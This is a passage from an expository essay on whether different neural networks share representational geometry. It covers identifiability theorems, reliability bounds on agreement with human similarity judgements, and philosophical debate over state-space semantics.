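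There is also evidence that agreement depends on the amount of data. Bangachev and colleagues compared large language models with models that convert text into points, and found closer agreement on common English words than on rare ones. The shortfall for rare words was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error would be. We would not expect this pattern if the agreement were an accident of starting weights. But rare words also tend to be split into several pieces before language models process them, so frequency may not fully explain the shortfall.

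### The same answers with a different geometry

A network can give correct answers without having any particular similarity ranking. For example, a small change to the network for cats, dogs and lorries can easily alter its ranking. The original prototypes were at (0.2, 0.8), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), with cats and dogs closest together.

If we replace the two activations, x and y, with x + y/2 and y/10, the output stage can recover y by multiplying the new second value by ten, and x by subtracting five times the new second value from the new first one. Every image can therefore get the same answer as before. But dogs and lorries are now the most similar pair, at a distance of 0.06. Dogs are 0.30 from cats, and cats are 0.31 from lorries.

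An even easier way to change the geometry is to add a hidden unit that records the image's brightness and set its output weights to zero. If the unit's activation varies enough, the similarity ranking will follow brightness, but the network's answers will stay the same. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the general rule that a network's outputs determine a property of its hidden layer only if every permitted network with those outputs has the same property. Similarity rankings don't meet this condition unless something further restricts which networks are permitted.

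Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out which restrictions are enough in a simple case. Their networks are linear and have one hidden layer, so each unit just outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. They assume that the hidden layer has at least as many units as the smaller of the input and output layers, and that the network has reached the lowest possible error on its training data. They assume nothing about the structure of the data or the training method.

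Many networks reach the same lowest error. Whether they share a geometry depends on what else about them has the smallest possible sum of squares.

| What is as small as possible, besides the error | Similarities between items in the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Almost arbitrary |
| The overall map from input to output | Almost arbitrary |
| The hidden activations and the output weights | Fixed by the training data |
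| The weights into and out of the hidden layer | Fixed by the training data, but usually in a different way |

Braun and colleagues illustrated "almost arbitrary" with a network that learned the positions of items in a hierarchy. They arranged the items' points in the hidden layer in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. When they instead minimised the hidden activations and output weights, items close together in the hierarchy had similar activations. When they minimised both sets of weights, the activations reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but have geometries that correlate imperfectly, even when the data completely determine each geometry.

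For faces, this result supports the earlier point about names. Suppose a linear network with one output per person is trained on the same number of photographs of each person, and no photograph is a weighted sum of the others. If its hidden activations and output weights are as small as possible, all the prototypes are equally far apart, just as the targets are. If training instead minimises the input and output weights, some people's prototypes can be closer together than others, because similarities among the photographs then affect the distances.

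Resistance to random errors in the weights may explain why real networks would end up with one of the fixed geometries. Braun and colleagues show that this resistance requires such a geometry, while accuracy on new data and resistance to random errors in the inputs do not. The altered network for cats, dogs and lorries suggests why. Its output stage multiplies the second hidden unit by ten, along with any error in that unit.

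The researchers could also change the activations of a non-linear network, which had 1,024 hidden units and classified handwritten digits, without changing its predicted label for any training image. They made its activations for 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants. They also made changes that left the outputs exactly the same, such as adding units that had no effect on the output. These altered networks did equally well on ordinary test images, but most lost accuracy faster when the researchers added random errors to the weights.

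High agreement between accurate networks is therefore informative. Since accuracy alone does not force a common geometry, something in the training must favour one.

### When training has to produce the same geometry

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which perfectly trained networks must have matching internal representations. Each theorem still allows some difference between the networks, and whether they rank similarities the same way depends on what that difference is.

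Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied the last hidden layer of networks that output probabilities. Let h be the list of activations for an input, and let each label a have a list of weights wₐ. The network's probability for label a is proportional to exp(wₐ · h), where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of labels a and b is then

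(wₐ − w_b) · h

Suppose a second network, with weights w′ and activations h′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Then (wₐ − w_b) · h = (w′ₐ − w′_b) · h′ for every pair of labels a and b. If there are as many linearly independent weight differences as hidden units, then h′ = Ah, where A is the same invertible matrix for every input.

The proof assumes identical probabilities, an output stage of this form, and at least one more label than there are hidden units. GPT-2, an early language model, has enough labels, because it chooses among about 50,000 word pieces and has far fewer hidden dimensions. Townsend's large face networks, with 80 hidden units, would need at least 81 people but had ten or fifteen. Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine the similarity ranking. The change from x and y to x + y/2 and y/10 is also made by a reversible matrix, and it moved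 the dogs next to the lorries.

Nearly identical probabilities guarantee much less. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* by rearranging the clusters in a network's last hidden layer, together with the weights of their labels. Each image keeps the same most likely label, but its cluster has new neighbours, so different labels come second and third. If the label weights are large, the network gives these other labels almost no probability, so the rearrangement barely changes the probabilities. In a numerical example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the label weights grew. The activations became no more alike, as a score that equals 1 when they match up to a linear transformation stayed at about 0.001.

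Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in practice when they trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last hidden layer. Trucks were between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The networks had almost equal losses on test images (1.19 and 1.18), but their output probabilities were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The pair therefore shows only that equal performance does not guarantee equal geometry. Two units also leave little room for ten categories. Trucks and automobiles were neighbours in both networks and in other retrainings, so part of the ranking was stable.

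They also proved a positive result, using a stricter measure of closeness that compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so counts differences among unlikely labels. If two networks are close enough on this measure, their last hidden layers must be similar up to the same kind of linear change. The theorem again requires enough labels, and the probabilities must vary across inputs and labels. On artificial data, networks with up to 256 units in their earlier layers were closer on this measure than networks with 16, and their last hidden layers agreed more. Townsend's large face networks also agreed more than the small ones, but there the compared layer itself differed in size.

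Similarity rankings need a stronger guarantee, one that allows only rotations, reflections and shifts. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove an approximate version that also covers earlier layers. They assume unlimited data, perfect training and identical outputs across runs. They also assume that the part of the network after the chosen layer changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The points from two runs then match, after the best rotation, reflection and shift, to within

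ε = c√(2L + L²) · Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the network. If no point is off by more than ε, no prototype is either, and no distance between prototypes can differ by more than 2ε. Two pairs of categories must therefore keep their order whenever their distances differ by more than 4ε.

The guarantee weakens quickly, since a distortion of only 1% makes the square root 0.14. A more basic difficulty for face networks is that if the output stage hardly changed any distance, the prototypes in the hidden layer would have to be almost as evenly spaced as the ideal outputs, and the networks would have little ranking to share. The theorem therefore can't explain the correlation of 0.81.

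Nelson and colleagues also measured how closely pairs of existing networks match. For two ResNet-18 image networks from separate runs, the average mismatch after the best rotation and rescaling was 21% of the full width of the cloud of points. For two small Pythia language models it was 15%. The theorem limits the worst-case error rather than the average, but even these averages are much too large to guarantee an identical ranking. Even a perfect match would not show that the networks had recovered the real factors behind the data. Nelson and colleagues need extra assumptions about how those factors produce the data to show that.

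Training settings can supply the missing restriction, as weight decay did for the linear autoencoders in the previous section. Shi and colleagues prove that if training takes very small steps, the difference EEᵀ − WᵀW stays at its starting value, where E is the matrix of weights that compresses the input and W is the matrix that reconstructs it. Each run's geometry therefore depends partly on its own starting weights. Very small starting weights make the difference almost zero in every run, and weight decay also removes it. Two runs may then agree because the researchers chose the same setting for both.

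The theory does not yet predict what happens in larger networks. Shi and colleagues expected image classifiers trained without weight decay to agree unreliably on nearest neighbours, but with 250,000 training images all 96 pairs of runs met the standard for agreement. Very small starting weights helped less than Shi and colleagues predicted. Townsend used the software's default settings for the face networks, so the typical size of the starting weights remains a possible shared cause of those networks' agreement. Retraining them with larger and smaller starting weights would test this possibility.

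## Agreement among networks and agreement with people

Psychologists who design tests distinguish reliability, which is agreement between repeated measurements, from validity, which is agreement with what the test is meant to measure. A shyness questionnaire is reliable if people score about the same a week later, but it is valid only if the high scorers are shy. The correlation of 0.81 for Townsend's large CAFE networks measures reliability. If the aim is to learn which of the ten people look alike to human viewers, validity is the correlation between the networks' distances and human judgements, and nobody has collected those judgements for these photographs.

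### The limit that reliability sets on validity

Reliability puts an exact upper limit on validity. Suppose we have a fixed set of pairs of faces, such as the 45 pairs among ten people. We rescale each network's list of distances for these pairs to have mean 0 and variance 1, and do the same with an outside list, such as average human ratings of how different the two faces in each pair look. The correlation between any two lists is then their covariance.

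Now average the lists of all N networks, pair by pair. The variance of this averaged list is the mean of all N² entries in the table of correlations between networks. N of these entries are 1, because each network correlates perfectly with itself, and the other N(N − 1) average r. The variance is therefore

[N + N(N − 1)r] / N² = (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The networks' average correlation with people, c, equals the covariance between the averaged list and the human list. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the human list has a standard deviation of 1, so

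c ≤ √[(1 + (N − 1)r) / N]

The two sides are equal when the human ratings rise in exact proportion to the networks' average distances. The proof also holds for Spearman's coefficient.

Townsend's 105 small networks have r = 0.07, so their average agreement with people cannot exceed 0.28, although a single network could still match people perfectly. For the twenty large CAFE networks, with r = 0.81, the limit is 0.91. Their average could be anywhere between −0.91 and 0.91, including zero.

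Two networks that agree closely with each other can still differ in how well they match people. As in the comparison with the Munsell system, we can treat correlations as angles, so a correlation of 0.81 between two networks corresponds to about 36°. If the human list is at 90° to one network's list, it can be as close as 54° to the other's. In that case, one network's correlation with people is 0 and the other's is 0.59.

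Turning the inequality round gives a minimum for the agreement among networks:

r ≥ (Nc² − 1) / (N − 1)

If twenty networks correlated with people at 0.9 on average, their average correlation with one another would have to be at least 0.80. Networks that agree closely with people must therefore also agree with one another, but the converse does not hold.

Low reliability also does less damage if we can average the networks' distances. As we average more networks, the correlation of the averaged list with people approaches c, the average for single networks, divided by the square root of the average correlation between networks. If the small face networks had an average correlation of 0.2 with people, their averaged distances would correlate with people at 0.71, because differences peculiar to individual networks would largely cancel. For the large networks, averaging would raise the correlation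 by only about a tenth, and any error they share would remain.

### Measuring similarity for people

The simplest method is to ask people for ratings. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) collected a widely used set of ratings for six groups of 120 pictures each, including animals, fruits and furniture. People rated pairs within a group from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"), and each pair received ten ratings. A group of 120 pictures has 7,140 pairs, so the method quickly becomes expensive as pictures are added. People may also use the scale differently, so that one person's 7 means the same as another's 5.

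Asking people to choose among three items avoids the need for a rating scale. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong, implying that the other two are the most similar. Another version shows a reference and asks which of two alternatives is more like it. *AlignFace* (2026) used this version for faces, with 480 triplets made from photographs of 120 people. Each triplet contained an original photograph and two edited versions of it, and 78 participants gave 8,880 answers. Researchers can then use an algorithm to represent the items as points whose distances match as many of the choices as possible. The number of triplets grows even faster than the number of pairs, from 120 for ten items to 280,840 for 120 items, so large studies have to sample them.

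People can also arrange items on a screen. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, showed participants six pairs of faces at a time. They dragged each pair along a vertical line according to how different its two faces looked, which directly ranked the six pairs by dissimilarity.

People differ in their answers, which limits how well any network can match them. The inequality above applies here, with people in place of networks. If the rankings of twelve people correlate with one another at 0.4 on average, no other ranking, from a network or a person, can have an average correlation above 0.67 with them. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling.

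Guo and colleagues compute it by averaging the participants' ranks and correlating the result with each participant. This is slightly too high, because each person's own answers are in the average. They therefore also compute a lower figure, leaving the person they are predicting out of the average. In the example with twelve people, this lower figure would be about 0.59 if every pair of people agreed equally well.

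When networks and people both vary, the two limits multiply. The average correlation between one of Townsend's twenty large networks and one of these twelve people could not exceed 0.91 × 0.67, or about 0.61. A network–person correlation of 0.5 would therefore not show that the networks match people poorly, even though the network–network correlation is 0.81. The result also depends on whether a study compares a network with individuals or with their average. In this example, a correlation of 0.4 with individuals would become 0.60 with the average of all twelve.

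### Human tests of face networks

Guo and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether face networks rank faces as people do. They used six networks with the same 16-layer design but different training. Two learned to name people, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces. Another two learned to compress and reconstruct faces, again one from each kind of image. The fifth learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, texture, pose and lighting used to generate a face. The sixth learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained each network from three random starts.

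864 people judged 72 sets of faces, with twelve people to a set. Half of the sets contained random pairs. For the other half, the researchers adjusted the faces step by step until the models disagreed about them. The procedure favoured faces on which two training runs of the same model agreed with each other but not with any other model. This produced several reliable rankings that conflicted, so they could not all match people's judgments.

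On random pairs of generated faces seen from the front, the six models matched people's judgments about equally well, with no significant differences. Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, had already found that very different models did about equally well on such faces. The six models ranked the random pairs similarly, so the test had little chance of separating them. The specially designed pairs did separate them, but which models did best depended on the faces.

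| Faces in the designed pairs | Models that matched people best |
|---|---|
| Generated, seen from the front | Four models, with no significant difference between them |
| Generated, one head turned 45° from the other | Inverse rendering; reconstructing photographs |
| Photorealistic | Naming people in photographs; naming objects |

All the models scored below the noise ceiling. On random pairs of generated faces, the gap was about three times as large when the heads faced different ways as when both faced forwards, measured in Fisher's z (a transformed scale for correlations). The network trained to name people in photographs did best on random photorealistic faces and worst on random turned ones. Training on faces gave no clear advantage, since the network trained on objects was one of the three best over all conditions.

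Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, obtained a more pessimistic result. They gave ten face-recognition networks and 177 people twenty pairs of photographs from a test for forensic scientists. On a standard measure of accuracy, the networks scored 87.6%, forensic examiners 91.0%, people with exceptional natural ability ("super-recognizers") 88.0%, and novices 76.2%.

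Networks and people were similarly accurate but ranked the pairs differently. For the thirteen pairs that showed the same person twice, the average rank correlation between a network and a person was 0.27. For the seven pairs that showed different people, it was −0.19, while examiners and super-recognizers agreed with each other at 0.37. Towler and colleagues conclude that the less alike two people look to human viewers, the more alike they are for the networks. Seven pairs are too few to support such a strong claim. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of seven items is typically about 0.4 above or below zero. All ten networks ranked the same seven pairs and had similar training, so averaging over them removes little of this uncertainty.

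*Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* compared one face network with average human ratings. For pairs of unrelated people, the two correlated moderately, at 0.43 to 0.47, whether both faces looked forwards or one was turned. For identical twins, the correlation was 0.19 when both faced forwards and 0.04 when one was turned by 45°. Agreement between people and a network can therefore disappear among the most similar faces even if it holds across a wider range of faces.

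These results suggest that Townsend's large networks would correlate positively but modestly with people's similarity judgments. One reason for doubt is that the groups in Townsend's networks did not necessarily follow gender, whereas in *Leveraging Computer Vision Face Representation to Understand Human Face Representation*, which used 595 faces, pairs that people judged dissimilar often differed in race or gender.

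Asking people to rate the similarity of the CAFE faces would test whether they agree with the networks, and rating only 45 pairs would take little effort. However, a correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to be significant, even if the 45 distances were independent. The fifteen people in the Yale set form 105 pairs, which lowers the threshold to about 0.16. A larger set of faces would be a better test of modest agreement.

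### When networks share their mistakes

Networks can resemble one another far more than they resemble people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, showed this by checking whether different systems make mistakes on the same pictures. Two accurate systems will both be right about most pictures anyway, so the researchers correct for chance. If the systems have accuracies p and q, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in a share

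e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of cases. If the observed share is o, their error consistency is κ = (o − e)/(1 − e). For two systems that are each right about 80 of 100 pictures, e is 0.68. If both are right or both wrong on 84 of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard ImageNet networks and a brain-inspired one, CORnet-S, with ten people. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. One experiment used 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with another object's texture.

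| Compared on pictures with conflicting cues | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |
| One person and another | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |

Differences between people cannot explain the low figures. When two systems are equally accurate, κ is the same as Pearson's r between their lists of right and wrong answers, so the limits above apply at least roughly. Under those limits, these two networks could have averaged a κ of up to about 0.58 with the ten people, but the actual average was 0.067. A plausible explanation is that ImageNet networks tend to judge by texture where people judge by shape, so the networks would share many mistakes that people don't make. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the networks' consistency with people was higher and rose with their accuracy on ImageNet.

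Part of the agreement among networks comes from the pictures. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, compared eleven very different networks on ImageNet's validation pictures. On 46.0% of the pictures at least ten of the networks were right, and on 11.5% at least ten were wrong. When they removed these pictures, the error consistency of many pairs of networks fell close to zero. Some of the fall is built into the method, because they removed the pictures on which the networks agreed. But the result does show that a high κ can come from a division into easy and hard pictures, much as a high correlation of distances can come from a division into categories.

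People have some sense of this division. When participants were shown one picture that networks always got right and one that networks always got wrong, they picked the easier one 81% of the time. Some of the same things may therefore make a picture difficult for both networks and people, even if they make different mistakes.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for differences between networks and people that might not show up with natural pictures. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as, for example, a photograph of a dog. The resulting image, called a model metamer, also produces nearly the same activations as the photograph in the network's later layers. If the network is insensitive to the same differences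 between images as people are, people should also see a dog in the metamer.

A metamer is an image or sound generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network layer as a natural one. For ten image networks, people could recognise metamers from early layers, but for the last layers they were close to guessing among 16 categories. Speech networks gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels. Other networks also generally failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, so these results do not show networks agreeing with one another against people. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised best were also the ones that people recognised best.

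Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes improved recognition by both people and other networks, though not to the level seen with natural pictures. Feather and colleagues infer that such training removes some of what is peculiar to a single network. In this experiment, what networks share with each other is a fairly good guide to what they share with people. The pictures with conflicting cues gave the opposite result, probably because many networks share a bias toward texture.

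### Results for newer models

In tests from 2025 and 2026, models' mistakes overlapped with people's more than Geirhos and colleagues found for conflicting cues, but still only partly. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test with unusual image distortions, the error consistency between vision models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models and people answered 960 questions about pictures. The best models reached about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. The pictures and tasks differ from those of 2020, so these figures do not measure progress directly.

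Similarly, for chart reading, *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that agreement between the models' pattern of mistakes and people's fell far short of the human noise ceiling on all six tests.

Models can also have difficulty with different questions than people do. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models on questions meant to be easy for people. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Models almost always solved logical deductions, which gave people the most trouble, but were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the person and not to faults in the question, so the human ranking may largely reflect where people get careless rather than how their understanding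 differs from the models'.

*Aligned Machine* (2026) asked people which of two options was more similar to a reference and compared their choices with distances in models that handle both images and text. Every model agreed with people most when comparing images with images, less when comparing images with text, and least when comparing texts with texts. On texts, some models agreed with people less than half the time, which is below chance.

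The lowest agreement comes from images that researchers construct to expose a particular model's weaknesses. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), agreement between four models and people on such images was between 45% and 55% (chance is 50%), even for images that all ten participants put in the same category. These images are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how often the models and people would disagree about ordinary photographs.

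### Typicality and generalization

On ordinary pictures, networks often agree with one another and with people. One example is their agreement about typicality, which is how well something represents its category. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Psychologists measure typicality by asking people to rate members of a category, perhaps from 1 to 7, or to list as many as they can in about 30 seconds. In the listing task, the members that more people name are counted as more typical.

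Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, found that networks classified typical pictures more confidently. Filus and Domańska (2025) extended the comparison to 42 networks of many designs in *What is the doggest dog?*. The networks' typicality rankings largely matched one another and human judgements. All 42 had learned from ImageNet, so the shared training pictures could explain much of the networks' agreement with one another, but not their agreement with people. A likely reason for the agreement with people is that frequent shapes and poses influence both human and network categories.

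A stricter test can reveal more disagreement between networks and people. *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) used 785 sets of five pictures. For each set, about 30 people had picked the most and the least typical picture. The study tested 15 models, each combining one of five networks with one of three theories of how categories work. The best model predicted both of a person's choices correctly 15.3% of the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, and predictions based on other people's choices were right 32.75% of the time, so the best model covered a little over a third of the gap between chance and human performance.

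That model measured typicality by closeness to the category's prototype, as Churchland had proposed, but its lead over the alternatives was not consistently significant. Simulations showed that all 15 models made distinguishable predictions. Several rankings can therefore match people's judgments about equally well while differing from one another. The limit above allows this whenever the match with people is only moderate.

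A second example is Shepard's law. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the tendency to treat two things alike falls with the distance d between them in a person's "psychological space", along a curve that has the same general shape everywhere and is usually close to e^(−d). *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization* (Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, 2025) looked for this curve in 24 vision models, using the ratings by Peterson and colleagues. Distances in every family of models gave a curve rather than a straight line. Distances between the models' points also accounted for about 87% of the variation in distances the researchers reconstructed from human judgements, compared with 8% for simple differences between pixels.

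The 87% applies to averages. The researchers sorted the picture pairs into 100 groups by model distance and compared the group means, which removes most of the disagreement over individual pairs. If the 7,140 pairs had been spread evenly over the groups, a correlation of only about 0.3 across individual pairs would have been enough to give 87%. The pairs were not spread evenly, and the real correlation may well be higher, but the 87% is not evidence of near-perfect agreement on individual pairs.

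All the models also made the same error of placing very similar pictures, such as two photographs of giraffes, farther apart than human judgements implied. *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models* (2025), a shorter study of 26 models by the same researchers, found that models trained to match pictures with text were among the closest to people.

Brain recordings suggest that networks learn features that the human brain also uses, but weight them differently. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021), compared networks with activity in a brain region that helps to recognise objects. Networks trained to name ImageNet objects explained 57% more of the explainable variation than untrained ones. Adjusting the weight of each network's features to fit the brain data then improved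 the match by 124%.

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025), Chen and Bonner asked which parts of a network resemble the brain. They found that the dimensions common to many different networks matched brain recordings best, while those peculiar to one network matched poorly. A few shared dimensions accounted for most of the resemblance. This supports using agreement among varied networks to find candidates for human-like structure, but a shared feature is not necessarily human-like, as the networks' preference for texture shows.

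### Training networks towards human judgements

If a network has the right features in the wrong proportions, researchers can use human judgements to correct the proportions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tested how well many image networks predicted people's odd-one-out choices. A network's size and design made little difference, but its training data and objective mattered more. A linear transformation of the activations, learned from some of the human choices, improved the predictions considerably. Such a transformation can change a similarity ranking, as it did for the cats, dogs and lorries, without adding information about the pictures.

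In the later paper *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the networks themselves. They first trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements, then used the similarities it produced to adjust other large vision models. The adjusted models agreed better with people on fine distinctions and on broad ones, such as that between animals and artefacts. They also did better on several other tasks, including recognising unusual images.

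Researchers have applied the same idea to faces. *PerFace* (2025) starts from ArcFace, one of the face-recognition networks that Towler and colleagues tested, and retrains it on human choices. Participants saw a reference face and two alternatives, and most of them chose one alternative as more similar. For each such triplet, training reduces

max(0, s₋ − s₊ + m)

where s₊ is the network's similarity between the reference and the face most people chose, s₋ is its similarity between the reference and the other face, and m is a margin. The penalty is zero once the chosen face is more similar to the reference than the other face by at least m. Otherwise, training moves the chosen face closer and the other one farther away.

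Such corrections need testing on new pictures and new people. When Inbar and Golan reweighted features to predict typicality, the gains disappeared on test data, possibly because each category had only one set of five pictures. New people are needed because a network could otherwise learn the habits of one group of participants.

Training networks to match people's choices also changes what we can infer when the networks agree. Two networks trained on the same choices will tend to agree because they had the same target, including any mistakes or cultural preferences in those choices. Their agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the ranking is a human one.

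## Whether shared geometry amounts to shared meaning

Suppose one network sorts grey paint chips into seven grades of lightness, and another sorts tones into seven grades of loudness. Each places its seven prototypes at equal intervals along a straight line. If we pair the grades in order, from darkest with quietest to lightest with loudest, the 21 distances between prototypes in one network are proportional to the 21 in the other, so their correlation is 1. This is unlikely to be chance, because only two of the 5,040 ways of pairing the grades give so high a correlation. The other way pairs the darkest grade with the loudest, so the distances don't determine which end of one scale goes with which end of the other. The correlation is perfect even though one network deals with light and the other with sound.

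Whether the two networks share any meaning depends on what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Churchland argued that it was the state's position in activation space.

### Position as content

Philosophers call Churchland's theory state-space semantics. In its early form, each axis of the space stood for a property, and a state's content was how much of each property it registered. Townsend gives Churchland's example of a colour space in which each axis codes for a range of wavelengths, so three coordinates specify a colour.

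Fodor and Lepore attacked this version in their 1992 book *Holism*. If two concepts are similar when they occupy similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people have the same space. They have it only if their axes stand for the same properties. But the theory was meant to explain sameness of meaning, and this account leaves it unexplained for the axes.

Churchland responded by giving up the fixed axes. By 1998 he held that a state's content depends on where it lies relative to the network's other states. He imagined two networks that sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, McCoys, Wilsons and Andersons. In each network, lines between the four prototypes form a solid with four corners. If one solid fits the other after a rotation, a shift or a reflection, the two networks organise the families in the same way, even if their units respond to different features.

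Real networks rarely fit exactly, so Churchland adopted the correlation of distances as a measure of how closely they fit. Laakso and Cottrell had designed this measure to answer Fodor and Lepore, and called it "a robust criterion of content similarity". They agreed with Fodor and Lepore that state-space semantics is holistic, so what someone means by "dog" depends on what that person means by everything else, including "lightbulb". Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication impossible, since no two people share all their thoughts. Laakso and Cottrell considered holism harmless if we can measure how closely two systems of thoughts match.

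Under Laakso and Cottrell's criterion, points represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations. Taken literally, this gives the lightness and loudness networks the same contents. In practice, Laakso and Cottrell avoid this result because they pair only points produced by the same stimulus. The pairing already establishes that both networks are responding to the same red sample, so the correlation shows only how similarly they arrange the samples.

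### Similar content and identical content

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that even a good measure of similar content could not replace identical content. Similar things, unlike identical ones, are alike only in some respects, and it can matter which. Lightness and loudness, for example, both have ordered grades but little else in common.

Their first example is the sentence "Nixon is dead", which is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" only had to mean something similar to being dead, it might mean being comatose on one's deathbed, and the sentence could be true of a living man. Settling for rough truth does not help, because dogs are similar to cats, but it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats.

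Similarity also fails to carry over from words to sentences. We understand "brown dog" and "brown cat" because "brown" contributes the same meaning to both. But the respect in which things are similar can change from one comparison to the next. A cat is similar to the leopard in "the leopard is on the mat" because both are felines, and the leopard is similar to an explosion because both are dangerous, yet nothing in "the explosion caused a lot of damage" is similar in meaning to "cat".

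The same difficulty affects explanations of what people do. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that the corner shop sells diamonds has a reason to go there. If they believe instead that it sells zircons, which manufacturers make to look like diamonds, they no longer have that reason. Fodor and Lepore add that minds are in large part for telling similar situations apart, such as a landscape with a tiger in it and one without.

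A defender of state-space semantics can partly answer the point about reasons. The desire and the belief belong to one person, so both lie in one space, where it makes sense to ask whether they involve the same region. Similarity would be needed only to compare one person with another. This doesn't help with the Nixon example, which concerns the relation between a word and the world, because the distances among a person's internal states don't determine who is dead. Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to reply that he was replacing the traditional questions about meaning rather than trying to answer them. They were unwilling to accept the replacement until someone said what the new questions were.

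### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore mainly objected that Churchland had not answered their question, which was how people with different beliefs can share a concept. For example, one person may believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara, and it is unclear whether they have the same concept of Nebraska. Each axis of a semantic space stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, whereas the axes of a neural space, or activation space, stand for neurons or hidden units. The correlation of distances addresses how networks with different numbers of units can be in similar states.

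Showing that matching neural states have matching contents requires a further argument, and Fodor and Lepore found none in Churchland's work. The general view that mental states are brain states does not supply one. It implies that two brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content, but it implies nothing about states that merely occupy corresponding places in brains of different sizes.

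They also offered a counterexample. Two people place rocks on scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light, and they agree on all three. The second person also has a scale for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but it is hard to believe that they mean the same thing by "rock".

The example counts against fitting a smaller space inside a larger one, which is how Fodor and Lepore understood Churchland's proposal. It counts less strongly against correlating distances, which uses every axis of both spaces. The second person's view of rocks changes how far rocks are from turtles and from much else, so the correlation would normally drop. It could stay high only if the test items differed little on the extra scale, for example if they were all rocks and metals.

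At the end of the paper, Fodor and Lepore reject the measure even as a way of classifying brain states. They argue that what kind of state a brain is in depends on what the state does. For example, a pattern of activity in a small group of neurons might make an animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain, with the same connections to one another, the same pattern may have another effect, or none.

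This objection does apply to the correlation of distances. If we copy the network for cats, dogs and lorries from the first section and swap the copy's output connections for cats and lorries, the copy calls every cat a lorry. The distances in its hidden layer have not changed, so they still correlate perfectly with those of the original. The correlation measures how a layer arranges its inputs, but not how the rest of the network uses that arrangement.

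### Networks that learned from different examples

Fodor and Lepore also worried about differences in experience. Much of what anyone knows about dogs depends on the particular dogs they have met, and philosophers call this collateral information. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, pointed out that Laakso and Cottrell had not addressed this worry, because all their networks had learned from the same colour samples.

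Calvo Garzón returned to the problem in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003). According to Townsend, he objected that the method works only for networks with identical inputs and identical categories. Such networks are an unrealistic model of people, who acquire the same concepts from different examples.

Townsend meets the objection about inputs by comparing prototypes, which do not require examples common to both networks. But somebody still has to decide which prototypes to pair across the networks, and that means deciding in advance that the paired prototypes belong to the same category.

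Sometimes items can be paired using the geometry alone. Townsend describes a 2012 study in which Raizada and Connolly took the similarity table for eight categories from one person's brain scans and removed the labels. They then tried every possible assignment of the labels and chose the one that best matched the average table of the other participants. Across six people, this recovered 44 of 48 labels, where random guessing would recover about six. However, the researchers already knew that everyone had been looking at the same eight categories. Given a table from the lightness network and reference tables for loudness, the same procedure would label shades of grey as degrees of loudness.

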